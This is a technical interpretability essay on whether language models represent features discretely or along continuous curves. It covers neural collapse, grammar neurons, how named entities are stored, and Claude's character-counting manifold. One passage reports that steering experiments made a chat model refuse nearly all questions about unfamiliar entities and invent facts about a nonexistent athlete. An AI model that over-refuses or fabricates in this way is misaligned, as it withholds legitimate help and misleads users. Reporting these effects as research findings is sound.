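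The code could be continuous even though the shapes jump. Reducing one latent moves the activation vector in a straight line. If the vectors for neighbouring positions lie along a curve, the straight line leaves that curve, and the decoder may map the result to a different position that it has learned. A simpler check, without an SAE or an ablation, would be to move an input point gradually along an axis and record whether its activation vector changes smoothly or in jumps.

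None of these experiments examined training, so they cannot show that the gradient argument explains whatever discreteness exists. Miao and colleagues leave a test on toy models to future work. Such a test could train two versions of a small network, with feature directions as explicit weights, on continuous positions without added noise or positional encodings. The first would be trained normally, and the second with updates rescaled so that weak and strong cases had equal influence on each direction. If the argument is right, features should narrow to separate regions during training in the first version and stay broad in the second.

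## How do tokens and grammar favour discrete features?

Unlike Dora-VAE, language models read and predict tokens from a fixed list, so their training data have sharp divisions in both the inputs and the prediction targets. Grammar adds more divisions. For example, a noun is usually either singular or plural.

### The input has one vector per token

A language model stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up these vectors to read a text, so apart from positional information, the first layer receives only vectors from this list. No text produces an input halfway between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", so training never penalises a layer whose response jumps somewhere between the two.

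Tokens are also easy to tell apart, because each position holds exactly one. Suppose a model assigns each of its 50,000 tokens a random vector of length 1 in 512 dimensions. There are 1.25 billion pairs, but even the largest overlap (dot product) between two vectors would probably be below 0.3. Because only one token is present at a time, these overlaps do not add up, so a threshold of 0.5 would identify every token correctly. Even a narrow layer therefore has room for an on/off feature for each token.

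In real models, related tokens tend to have similar vectors. A model could, for example, place the tokens for the numbers 1 to 100 along a smooth curve, and later layers could apply one smooth function to the whole curve. The inputs would still be 100 separate points, but the model would process them as samples of a continuous quantity. Attention also mixes in information from other positions, and 50,000 tokens can form 125 trillion three-token texts. The limited vocabulary is therefore no longer much of a constraint after the first few layers.

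### The output gives no credit for near misses

At the output, the model gives each token a score, which is the dot product of the last activation vector with an output vector for that token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next.

If the next token is "Tuesday", the loss is the same whether the model gave the remaining probability to "Wednesday" or to "banana". When a model predicts a number under squared error, by contrast, guessing 3.9 instead of 4 adds almost no loss.

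The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's score is the probability the model gives that token. If the correct token is "Tuesday" and the model gives it 0.6, "Wednesday" 0.3 and everything else 0.1 in total, training pushes "Wednesday" down three times as hard as all the other wrong tokens combined. Training therefore pushes hardest to separate a token from its closest competitors, which a continuous representation would blur together. But if "Wednesday" is correct in other, similar texts, the pushes balance once the model's probabilities match how often each day occurs.

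Predicting a token is a classification task in which each token in the vocabulary is a class. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) infers from this that language models should show *neural collapse*, the clearest known case of a loss function gathering examples into separate points.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training examples. The loss can still fall at that stage. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, for instance, lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the last-layer activation vectors developed a simple geometry. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe it as four properties:

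- The vectors for each class converge to their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, as measured from the overall average.
- The output vector for each class lines up with the class mean.
- The network picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With K classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), so the angle between them is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The activation vectors then occupy only K separate points.

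The loss depends on an image's activation vector only through the class scores. Moving the vectors for all dog pictures in the same direction lowers the loss, and keeping the breeds apart doesn't lower it further.

It is less clear whether collapse happens for new inputs. In *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an AIhub interview about the discovery, the researchers said they also saw collapse on test data, but that it happened much more slowly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not appear on test data for a standard image classifier. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* likewise concludes that the activations of deep networks do not support the collapse hypothesis. Some of the collapse may therefore come from repeatedly fitting the same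 training examples.

Collapse also differs from having discrete features, as an experiment in *Structure Before Collapse* illustrates. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", for each of 800 inputs. Each input consisted of an arbitrary ID, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The loss treated the labels as unrelated.

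After 30 passes through the data, the similarity between two activation vectors depended on how many attributes they shared, so a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue star. By 10,000 passes, the vectors had moved towards eight equally separated points. A direction can still separate the red labels from the blue ones when the points are equally separated, but the same is true of any other split of the eight labels. Full collapse would therefore leave discrete labels, but "red" would no longer have a special role as a feature. The attributes were most visible before that point, and they were discrete because Zhao and colleagues had defined them that way.

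### How far do language models collapse?

Wu and Papyan note that language models break every usual condition for neural collapse. They have far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training usually stops after at most a few passes through the data, and the same context can have several continuations. The last of these differences matters most here. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, more than half of the texts begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows the phrase only three-quarters of the time.

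If we treat "comma" and "anything else" as the two outcomes, the average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.75. At a probability of 0.99, the average loss is 1.16. Training therefore pushes the comma's score towards an intermediate value instead of an extreme one.

Zhao and colleagues note that long contexts are almost always unique, so each appears in the training data with only one continuation. The best fit to those data is therefore complete certainty, as in a classifier. But a network can reach that certainty only by memorising the continuations, which usually takes repeated passes over the data. For a new context, its best prediction is the probabilities that similar contexts support. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to training on fresh text.

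Wu and Papyan measured collapse in 230 small language models that they trained on TinyStories, grouping the last activation vectors by the token that came next. In larger and longer-trained models, the vectors in each group were less spread out relative to the distances between groups, and the group means were more evenly distributed. However, the means did not consistently line up with the output vectors as the models grew.

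However, their measure of spread may exaggerate the trend. It divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between means, so doubling every vector's length cuts the result to a quarter without changing the arrangement. The token means did get longer with model width and training. Abrahao (2026) reports that the same kind of measure produced a spurious scaling trend in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

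Abrahao instead splits the total variance of the vectors into shares, which do not depend on their length. The method groups positions by their next token, and then sorts the tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their mean vectors. These are the shares near the end of 13 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% |
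| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% |
| Different categories | 4–12% |

The first share would be zero if collapse were complete, and it did not decline consistently with model size. It was still 69% in a fourteenth model, GPT-2 XL, which had an unusual geometry.

Real models seem to have an early phase like the one in the synthetic languages. In the Pythia models, the share for categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and later fell to 5–7%. It then partly recovered in four of the six sizes, so training did not end in collapse. This suggests that the output loss separates tokens to some extent, but most of the variation in the last layers is information about context.

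### Assembling words from tokens

Tokens often don't match the units of meaning a model needs. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". Expressions such as "social security" also span more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues adopt an earlier hypothesis that early layers merge tokens into a larger pseudo-vocabulary of words and phrases.

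A transformer can detect a pair of adjacent tokens, such as "social security", in only two steps. An attention head copies "social" from the previous position to the position of "security", and a neuron there responds if both are present. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but only one pair can end at a given position. Like single tokens, pairs are therefore clearly present or absent, and they exclude each other. This suits them to superposition, because only one pair at a time can cause false signals.

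In the compound-word experiments described earlier, many neurons seemed to respond almost exclusively to one expression when Gurnee and colleagues compared it only with pairs containing one of its words. In a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to unrelated expressions. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

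Three such neurons together cleanly separated "social security", although each alone was ambiguous. This is evidence that the feature is close to discrete in value. But Gurnee and colleagues tested only features they could label yes or no, and they are not confident that their findings extend to continuous features.

"This text is in French" differs because the evidence builds up. Suppose 1% of texts are French, and each token is three times as likely in French as in the alternatives. Treating the tokens as independent, the probability that the text is French is then

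- 8% after two tokens
- 45% after four
- 88% after six
- 98.5% after eight

A model that represents this probability needs graded values for the first few tokens, but almost none after that. So the same feature can look continuous at the start of a text and on/off later.

One neuron that responded to French text also responded to French names in text in other languages. This might happen if the neuron keeps a running estimate of the language from individual clues, but not if it is a strict yes/no feature for the language of the text. The 70-million-parameter model did use this information, since setting a single French neuron to zero raised its loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model the increase was only 0.2%, presumably because other neurons carried much of the same information.

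### Near-discrete grammar

Boleda argues that grammar creates a similar pressure. English speakers have to choose between "is" and "are", and "not" usually reverses what a sentence claims. A model that gets the number or tense wrong predicts the wrong token, so tracking these distinctions improves its predictions. Boleda counts a model's behaviour as near-discrete when a small part of the network plays an interpretable causal role in representing or processing one piece of linguistic information.

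Her most direct examples come from Bau and colleagues (2019), who changed single neurons in a machine translation system. In the input "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", changing one neuron at the word "supported" turned the French verb from the past tense ("a appuyé") into the present ("appuie"). Another change switched the gender of a Spanish translation of "the interested parties", turning the article, noun and adjective together from feminine ("las partes interesadas") to masculine ("los partidos interesados").

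Later studies found similar specialisation in language models. Durrani and colleagues (2023) identified a neuron in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that responds to verbs in the simple past. A 2024 study of separately trained copies of GPT-2 found that some grammatical neurons, and one that responds to negation, recur across copies. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) found that Gemma 2B uses the same group of components for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. Besides the BERT head that links "its" to a noun, Boleda describes one that attends sharply from "her" back to "she".

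These examples show that grammatical information can be highly localised, but not that its values are discrete. Bau and colleagues' tense neuron could hold a graded estimate of how likely the past tense is, and the translation would still switch abruptly because a French verb has to take one form or another. Telling whether the neuron is graded or discrete would require looking at the distribution of its values, or changing its value gradually and tracking the probabilities of both verb forms. The sharp attention heads are stronger evidence of discreteness, because a head that gives nearly all its attention to one word has a saturated softmax.

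Boleda also reports evidence of less tidy representations. In the translation system, gender and number were spread over more neurons than tense was. Around 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small appear to have more than one role. She acknowledges that her definition of "near-discrete" is fuzzy.

Language is fuzzy too. "Not unhappy" does not mean "happy", and linguists disagree about where some parts of speech begin and end. "Sneeze" normally takes no object, yet people understand "They sneezed the foam off the cappuccino". Word meaning is even less discrete, since there is no firm rule for when to use "fast" rather than "swift".

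We might therefore expect models to have more discrete features for grammar than for word meaning. Boleda observes that the evidence for near-discrete behaviour comes overwhelmingly from areas like grammar, where symbolic theories have worked best. But she chose to focus on near-discrete examples, mostly from grammar, so we can't tell from her review how large the difference is.

Even when grammatical categories are clear-cut, a model can be uncertain which one the next word will belong to. Abrahao split the loss of four models into uncertainty about the next word's part of speech and uncertainty about which word of that type would follow. Part of speech accounted for 52–54% of the loss, so these models often had to spread probability over several grammatical categories.

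### Graded quantities from discrete tokens

If writers continue "A group of students" with "is" 60% of the time and "are" 40% of the time, the best difference between the two tokens' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. After "A student", where they might use "is" 99.9% of the time, the best difference is 6.9. The best difference depends on the context, so the last activation vector needs to vary along the direction that separates "is" from "are".

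Abrahao turns this into a lower bound for a category with two tokens:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here D is the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean, and q is the average probability of the first token. I is the mutual information between the context and the choice of token, and R is the greatest allowed distance between the two output vectors. If context does not affect the choice, I is zero and the activation vectors may all be identical. If half the contexts give the first token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, then I is 0.37 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and with R = 1, D must be at least 1.47.

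In that example, however, the vectors need only two positions, one for each kind of context. The bound shows that they must spread out, but on/off features alone could produce that spread. They could also account for the large share of variance that comes from context.

On/off features can also combine to produce graded probabilities. For example, adding up ten yes/no clues with different weights can give up to 1,024 different scores. The model represents this score along a single direction and uses it to set a probability, so the score is a graded feature built from discrete ones.

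Counting is another example. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over a text and reads an on/off marker at each position outputs the fraction of positions with the marker. In texts of up to 100 tokens, this fraction can take 3,045 different values. The nesting-depth signal in the Python models of Gao and colleagues was an average of this kind. A model that has to break lines at a fixed width needs a character count, which no single token provides either.

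## Why might each named entity need its own direction?

A *named entity* is the particular person, place, organisation or work that a name refers to. The internet text used to train a language model names millions of entities, far more than the fairly small number of categories that grammar sorts words into. The case for giving each entity its own direction starts from how names refer to things.

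### Reference is all or nothing

Boleda, citing the philosopher Gottlob Frege, counts reference among the largely discrete parts of meaning. Whether "Elizabeth Blackburn won the Nobel prize" is true depends on which Elizabeth Blackburn the speaker means. There are at least two, a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida, and nobody is partly one and partly the other. Similarly, combining the names Michael Jordan and Serena Williams into "Michael Williams" doesn't name someone halfway between them.

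Confusing two people with similar names usually increases a model's loss more than confusing "fast" with "swift", since knowing where one Elizabeth Blackburn works does not help predict where the other does. Suppose a model cannot tell two people apart, and texts mention their employers equally often. The best it can do is give each employer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each time. With ten indistinguishable people, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Training therefore strongly favors keeping different people's directions apart.

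The name "Elizabeth Blackburn" alone could refer to the laureate or the judge, so an activation vector might contain the laureate's direction with value 0.9 and the judge's with value 0.1. The entities' directions could then be discrete while the values along them remain graded.

### More people than neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also think that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, probably stores information about more people than it has neurons, which number about 5 million. If so, it cannot have a separate neuron for each person. The number of people is a guess, but even if it is right, the model has room to give each person a direction nearly perpendicular to the others.

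Recognising the names is harder, because a first name and a surname are at least two tokens, and most surnames split further. A linear function cannot recognise such combinations in general, because it can only score each part of the name and add the scores. The total for "Michael Jordan" plus the total for "Serena Williams" therefore equals the total for "Michael Williams" plus the total for "Serena Jordan", so no threshold can accept both athletes' names and reject both mixed names. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs a nonlinear step to detect the sequence of tokens and add information about the person.

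### A network that recognises eight athletes

A small hand-built network shows how this step can work. Its input is one first name and one surname from a list of eight famous athletes, and it has to decide whether the two belong together. The network has six neurons. Each neuron covers four of the athletes, and each athlete has a different set of three neurons. A neuron computes

ReLU(F + S − 1),

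where F is 1 if the first name belongs to one of its four athletes and 0 otherwise, and S is the same for the surname. It therefore responds only if both names are on its list. The network counts the responses and accepts the name if there are more than 2.5.

| Input | Neurons that respond | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3 and 5 | Accepted |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 and 3 | Rejected |
| Babe Jordan | None | Rejected |

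Neurons 1 and 3 respond to "Peyton Ruth" because they cover both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth. No two athletes share all three of their neurons, so at most two neurons respond to a mismatched name. The design scales well, needing 12 neurons for 64 people and 40 for a million. But with 40 neurons, 19 would respond to the closest mismatched names and 20 to a correct one, which leaves little room for noise.

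Each athlete has a direction in this network, even though no neuron represents only one athlete. A later layer can detect Peyton Manning by adding up neurons 1, 3 and 5 and subtracting 2.

When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, a couple of its neurons worked as in the hand-built version. Others formed pairs that detected wrong combinations. For these pairs, each first name has a score and the matching surname has the opposite score, for example +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A correct name adds up to 0, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in each pair responds to positive totals and the other to negative ones.

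Two neurons are enough to check any number of names this way, provided that no two people share a first name or surname. If the network accepts Michael Jordan, Michael Jackson and Janet Jackson, its scores will lead it to accept "Janet Jordan" as well. Two-neuron networks also learned this method in training, but they did so reliably only with suitable starting weights or other help.

The subtraction method has no direction for any individual. Every correct name produces the same output, zero from both neurons, so later layers cannot distinguish Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. A model can therefore recognise that a name is familiar without having a direction for each person. It needs those directions only when later layers have to retrieve facts about a particular person.

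### When a memorised example gets its own direction

Those facts are arbitrary, so a model has to memorise them. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied memorisation in toy networks. Each input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active, and the network had to compress the input into two numbers and then reconstruct it.

With few training examples, the networks gave each example its own direction instead of representing the general features. The examples' vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With several thousand examples, the networks represented five of the general features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate numbers of examples, the structure was messy, and the error on new data rose before it fell again.

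The general features appeared at about 5,000 examples in the original experiment, and at about 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher. Jermyn also varied how rare the features were. The networks switched to general features once each feature appeared roughly ten times in the training data, although the pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

Directions for single examples can also coexist with directions for general features. Jermyn repeated single examples within a larger set. Two or three repetitions made no difference, but an example that appeared five times among 30,000 got its own direction and displaced one of the five general features.

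A famous person is like the repeated example, because many texts state the same facts about them. A language model might therefore have a separate direction for each entity that appears often in its training data, and represent the rest with general features. But the toy data made memorisation unusually easy. Two random inputs shared an active feature only about 1% of the time, whereas two footballers have much in common. Henighan and colleagues say they chose the set-up to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

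### Known and unknown names in language models

Language models appear to distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they cannot. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They looked for SAE latents that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other.

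The best latents worked across all four types of entity. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on "20 Angry Men", which is not a real film. This fits the argument from reference, since a title that differs from a famous one by a single word is not nearly famous as a result.

Ferrando and colleagues also added these directions to the activation vectors of the chat versions. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the activation vectors themselves. The researchers found similar latents in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

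Such latents indicate whether a model knows an entity, but not which entity it is, much like the yes/no output of the athlete network. They also don't show that familiarity is on or off, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities that fell between known and unknown. The later benchmark *PhantomBench* (2026) found that language models behave much the same towards rare concepts as towards invented ones. So a model can fail to treat an entity as known even when the entity exists and appears in the training data.

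*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tests whether a single activation vector identifies an entity. The researchers took the vector at the last token of a name and fed it back into the model without the surrounding text. They also trained one extra vector to prompt the model to write out the whole name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, while the best-performing model on random three-token sequences reproduced only 9%.

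A name's frequency in a large collection of training text affected success more than its number of tokens did. One model's success rate rose from 64% to 93% when it could also see the original text, so the last token's vector often does not contain the full name. For frequent names, though, the model clearly combines the tokens into something specific, which could be a direction for the entity or a detailed description of it. The wrong answers were usually close in meaning to the right ones, which fits a description slightly better.

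### Coffee shops and missing latents

If a model has a separate direction for every entity it has information about, it must have an enormous number of directions. Olah made this argument in another note in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. His team had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million latents on a version of Claude, the company's language model, and found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections.

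Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. From this he inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found, which would be more than a billion. Claude also had information about Olah, although the team was far from finding a "Chris Olah" latent. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and suggested that the rarest might be effectively impossible to find.

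The estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for everything it knows about. Without that assumption, a simpler explanation for the missing latents is that Claude has no separate feature for each coffee shop. Claude's ability to answer a question about a shop shows that it has information about the shop, but not how it stores that information.

### Two other ways to store an entity

A model could represent an entity by combining attributes that the entity shares with others. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicated a person's gender, whether the person was alive, and which sport they played. They suggest that a model would more naturally represent "living female soccer player" by combining three such features than by having a separate fourth feature. The sport neurons also responded to all kinds of words about a sport, not just to athletes' names,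 and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Individuals could also be represented as bundles of attributes. Twenty-three independent yes/no attributes have 8.4 million combinations, which is more than the number of neurons in GPT-3. Real attributes are correlated, so a model would need more of them, but still far fewer than one direction per person. The point halfway between two people would then describe someone with a mixture of their attributes, even if no such person exists.

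Representing a person as a bundle of attributes works less well for facts that are true of only one person, such as a spouse's name. The model could treat "married to Michelle" as another attribute, but then it would need an enormous number of attributes. Otherwise, some later neuron would have to respond to the exact combination of attributes, and therefore to that individual.

A model could instead spread its knowledge of an entity through its weights, without a direction for the entity itself. When asked which street a coffee shop is on, it might combine the tokens of the shop's name with the word "street". A question about the shop's opening hours might use different neurons, so no activation vector would have to represent the shop. The two-neuron athlete network is an extreme example, because its weights contain every correct pair but its neurons produce the same output for all of those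 pairs.

The counting argument shows that the model needs a nonlinear step to recognise names made of several tokens, but it doesn't show what that step writes. It could write a direction for the person, a set of shared attributes, or just the answer to the current question.

### How experiments could tell them apart

Removing a candidate direction from the activation vector, or adding it where the text has no name, should have different effects in each case.

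| How the model stores a person | Removing the candidate direction | Adding it to a text without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Own direction | The model loses most facts about this person and no one else | The model recalls most facts about this person |
| Bundle of attributes | The model loses one attribute of everyone who has it | The model recalls one attribute |
| Spread through the weights | The model loses a few facts at most | The model recalls a few facts at most |

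In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on single neurons. A neuron adds its output along a fixed direction, so it can serve as the candidate. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that responded strongly and consistently to one entity across prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump". They tested 200 popular entities in seven models and found the clearest effects in Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the best candidate was in the first six of that model's 28 layers.

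Multiplying the output of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 entities.

They also tested whether an entity's neurons could make the model recall facts about it without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the activation vector at that position to an average over entities, and activated one entity's neurons. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. A correct first token was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of these questions, compared with 2% when they used another entity's neurons. A single neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, and using several neurons raised this to 42.

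This is good evidence that some popular entities have something like their own direction. Obama and Trump share many attributes, so erasing a shared attribute such as "US president" should have damaged recall for both. But multiplying a neuron's output by −3 reverses its usual signal instead of just removing it. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the added signal separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the results look better.

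Some of the neurons on their list may respond to a word rather than an entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the end of the name. The Obama neuron is harder to explain this way, since it remained the top candidate for most misspellings of his name. The neuron for Paris was likewise consistent across languages.

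The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families, and Yona and colleagues note that their search could miss entities stored across many neurons. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons, so millions of entities could not each have their own neuron there. The results therefore don't show how models store obscure people or coffee shops.

To rule out bundles more firmly, researchers could compare similar people, such as two footballers of the same age, nationality and position. If adding one player's direction restores his birthplace and his spouse's name, but not the other player's, shared attributes are an unlikely explanation. Repeating this for less and less famous entities would show whether separate directions are replaced by bundles or scattered facts, as the results from toy networks suggest.

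Researchers could use people who share a name to test whether features are discrete in value. They could start with a text about the Elizabeth Blackburn who won the Nobel prize, add clues one at a time that point to the judge of the same name, and record the activation vector at the name after each clue. If the model switches between two on/off features, the vector should jump from one direction to the other. If it keeps a graded estimate of who the text is about, the value of the laureate's feature should fall gradually as the value of the judge's rises.

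## When do networks represent a quantity continuously?

Emails, source code and court rulings often wrap their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but tokens are not labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, does this. The paper is probably the most detailed account of a language model representing a quantity along a continuous curve.

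### Counting characters in a line

The model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the lines had at most 50 characters and the current one had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten more characters including the space and full stop, so the model had to break the line first.

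Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a range of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude predicted the new breaks well at every width.

They first examined the model with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents responded to the number of characters in the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. The latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. At most counts, two latents were active at once.

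They then averaged the activation vectors after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Adding up only the ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

A linear function of the activation vector also predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). This result is equally compatible with a single graded feature along one direction and with a curve. For example, the height of a point on a spiral staircase is a linear function of its position, even though the staircase curves.

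Two interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

They could also disrupt the count by inserting characters into the text. The string "@@" marks a position in files that record changes to code, and some of the attention heads involved in counting respond to it somewhat as they do to a line break. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mostly related to code.

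A character count is a whole number, so these experiments cannot show what the model does with 42.5 characters. But the representation has no gaps between neighbouring counts. Classifiers trained to identify the count from the activation vector after the first layer were typically off by five characters, so they could not reliably distinguish 42 from 43. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found wide gaps between the representations of weekdays.

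### Why the curve ripples

Storing the count along a single direction would require a large range of values. If neighbouring counts are one unit apart, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation makes the counts harder to tell apart, because only the vectors' angles then differ. Seen from the origin, a straight line spans at most 180 degrees, so 150 counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

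Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts well, but it would take 150 dimensions instead of six. It would also make the code fragile, because an estimate off by one character would be as far from the correct direction as one off by a hundred.

A curve lets similar counts have similar vectors without large differences in length. Chris Olah noted in his July 2024 note for Anthropic that neighbouring directions on a curve are nearly parallel, but the model may still have to tell them apart. He suggested that a network might therefore bend the curve through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. The smaller components of the data, which researchers might dismiss as noise, could then be essential for distinguishing neighbouring values.

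For example, suppose a quantity goes round a circle, like the time of day, and θ is its angle. The simplest representation is the flat circle (cos θ, sin θ). A network with five dimensions could add a faster wave:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

These vectors still have length 1, but close neighbours are about 1.4 times as far apart as on the flat circle. Adding a third wave, in seven dimensions, makes them twice as far apart. The overlap between two of the five-dimensional vectors depends only on the angle between the values they represent:

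| Angle between the two values | Overlap of their vectors |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 |
| 60° | 0.20 |
| 90° | −0.20 |
| 120° | −0.20 |
| 180° | 0.20 |

Ideally, the overlap would fall to zero for distant values and stay there. Five dimensions are too few for that, so the overlap goes negative and then positive again. The vectors for different counts in Claude show the same pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*.

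They explain the ripples by starting with the ideal overlaps and finding the best approximation in a few dimensions, which keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

The ripples are also interference. If a latent has the direction v(0°), reading it when the true value is 180° gives a false signal of 0.2. Any two features whose directions overlap interfere in this way. A later layer can remove the false signal with a threshold or a softmax. The table therefore describes both the shape of a curve and the interference between separate features.

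Claude's curve is only roughly a sum of waves, because a character count does not wrap around and the representation is coarser at high counts. But waves captured at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible components did.

### How attention heads compare two curves

The model detects that a line is nearly full by comparing two curves, one representing the number of characters in the line so far and the other representing the width of earlier lines. It writes the second curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of vectors from the current position and the earlier one.

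If both quantities were stored along single directions, this score would be proportional to their product. With 42 characters in a line of at most 50, the product is 2,100. With 100 characters in a line of at most 150, it is 15,000, even though the line has far more room left. No threshold on the product can identify lines that are nearly full.

Representing the count and the width as curves makes it possible to compare them. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads", whose weights rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score is then highest when a few characters remain, whatever the width. One set of weights can do this for every count because increasing θ by a fixed amount rotates each sine–cosine pair in v(θ) by a fixed angle. A single matrix can therefore move the whole curve along itself.

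One boundary head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output was similar for both. Claude combines several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the values in the relevant range. The original character count is computed in a similar way. Each of the main heads in the first layer writes roughly along one direction, and their outputs add up to a curve.

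Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. Some late latents are active only when the next token is too long. The direction that represents the character count therefore varies continuously, but the count's final effect on the text is nearly binary.

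### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found a less clear case in 2024, in which weekdays and months form circles. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activation vectors that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

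Their definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical, so they separately tested whether models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the correct answers.

| Model | Weekday questions (of 49) | Month questions (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did poorly at calendar arithmetic despite its circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle. They moved the activation vector to another day's position in this plane and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside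 and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results suggested that the angle represents the day.

This is strong evidence that the plane represents the starting day, but it doesn't show that the positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues recorded the model's top answer at each position. Because there are only seven possible answers, even a smooth sweep round the circle would produce seven separate regions.

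Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that positions between days on the weekday circle don't represent anything, so the circle is better described as seven separate points in a useful arrangement. Months may differ, because a date such as 15 March gives a model something to represent between the start of March and the start of April.

### Why training produces curves

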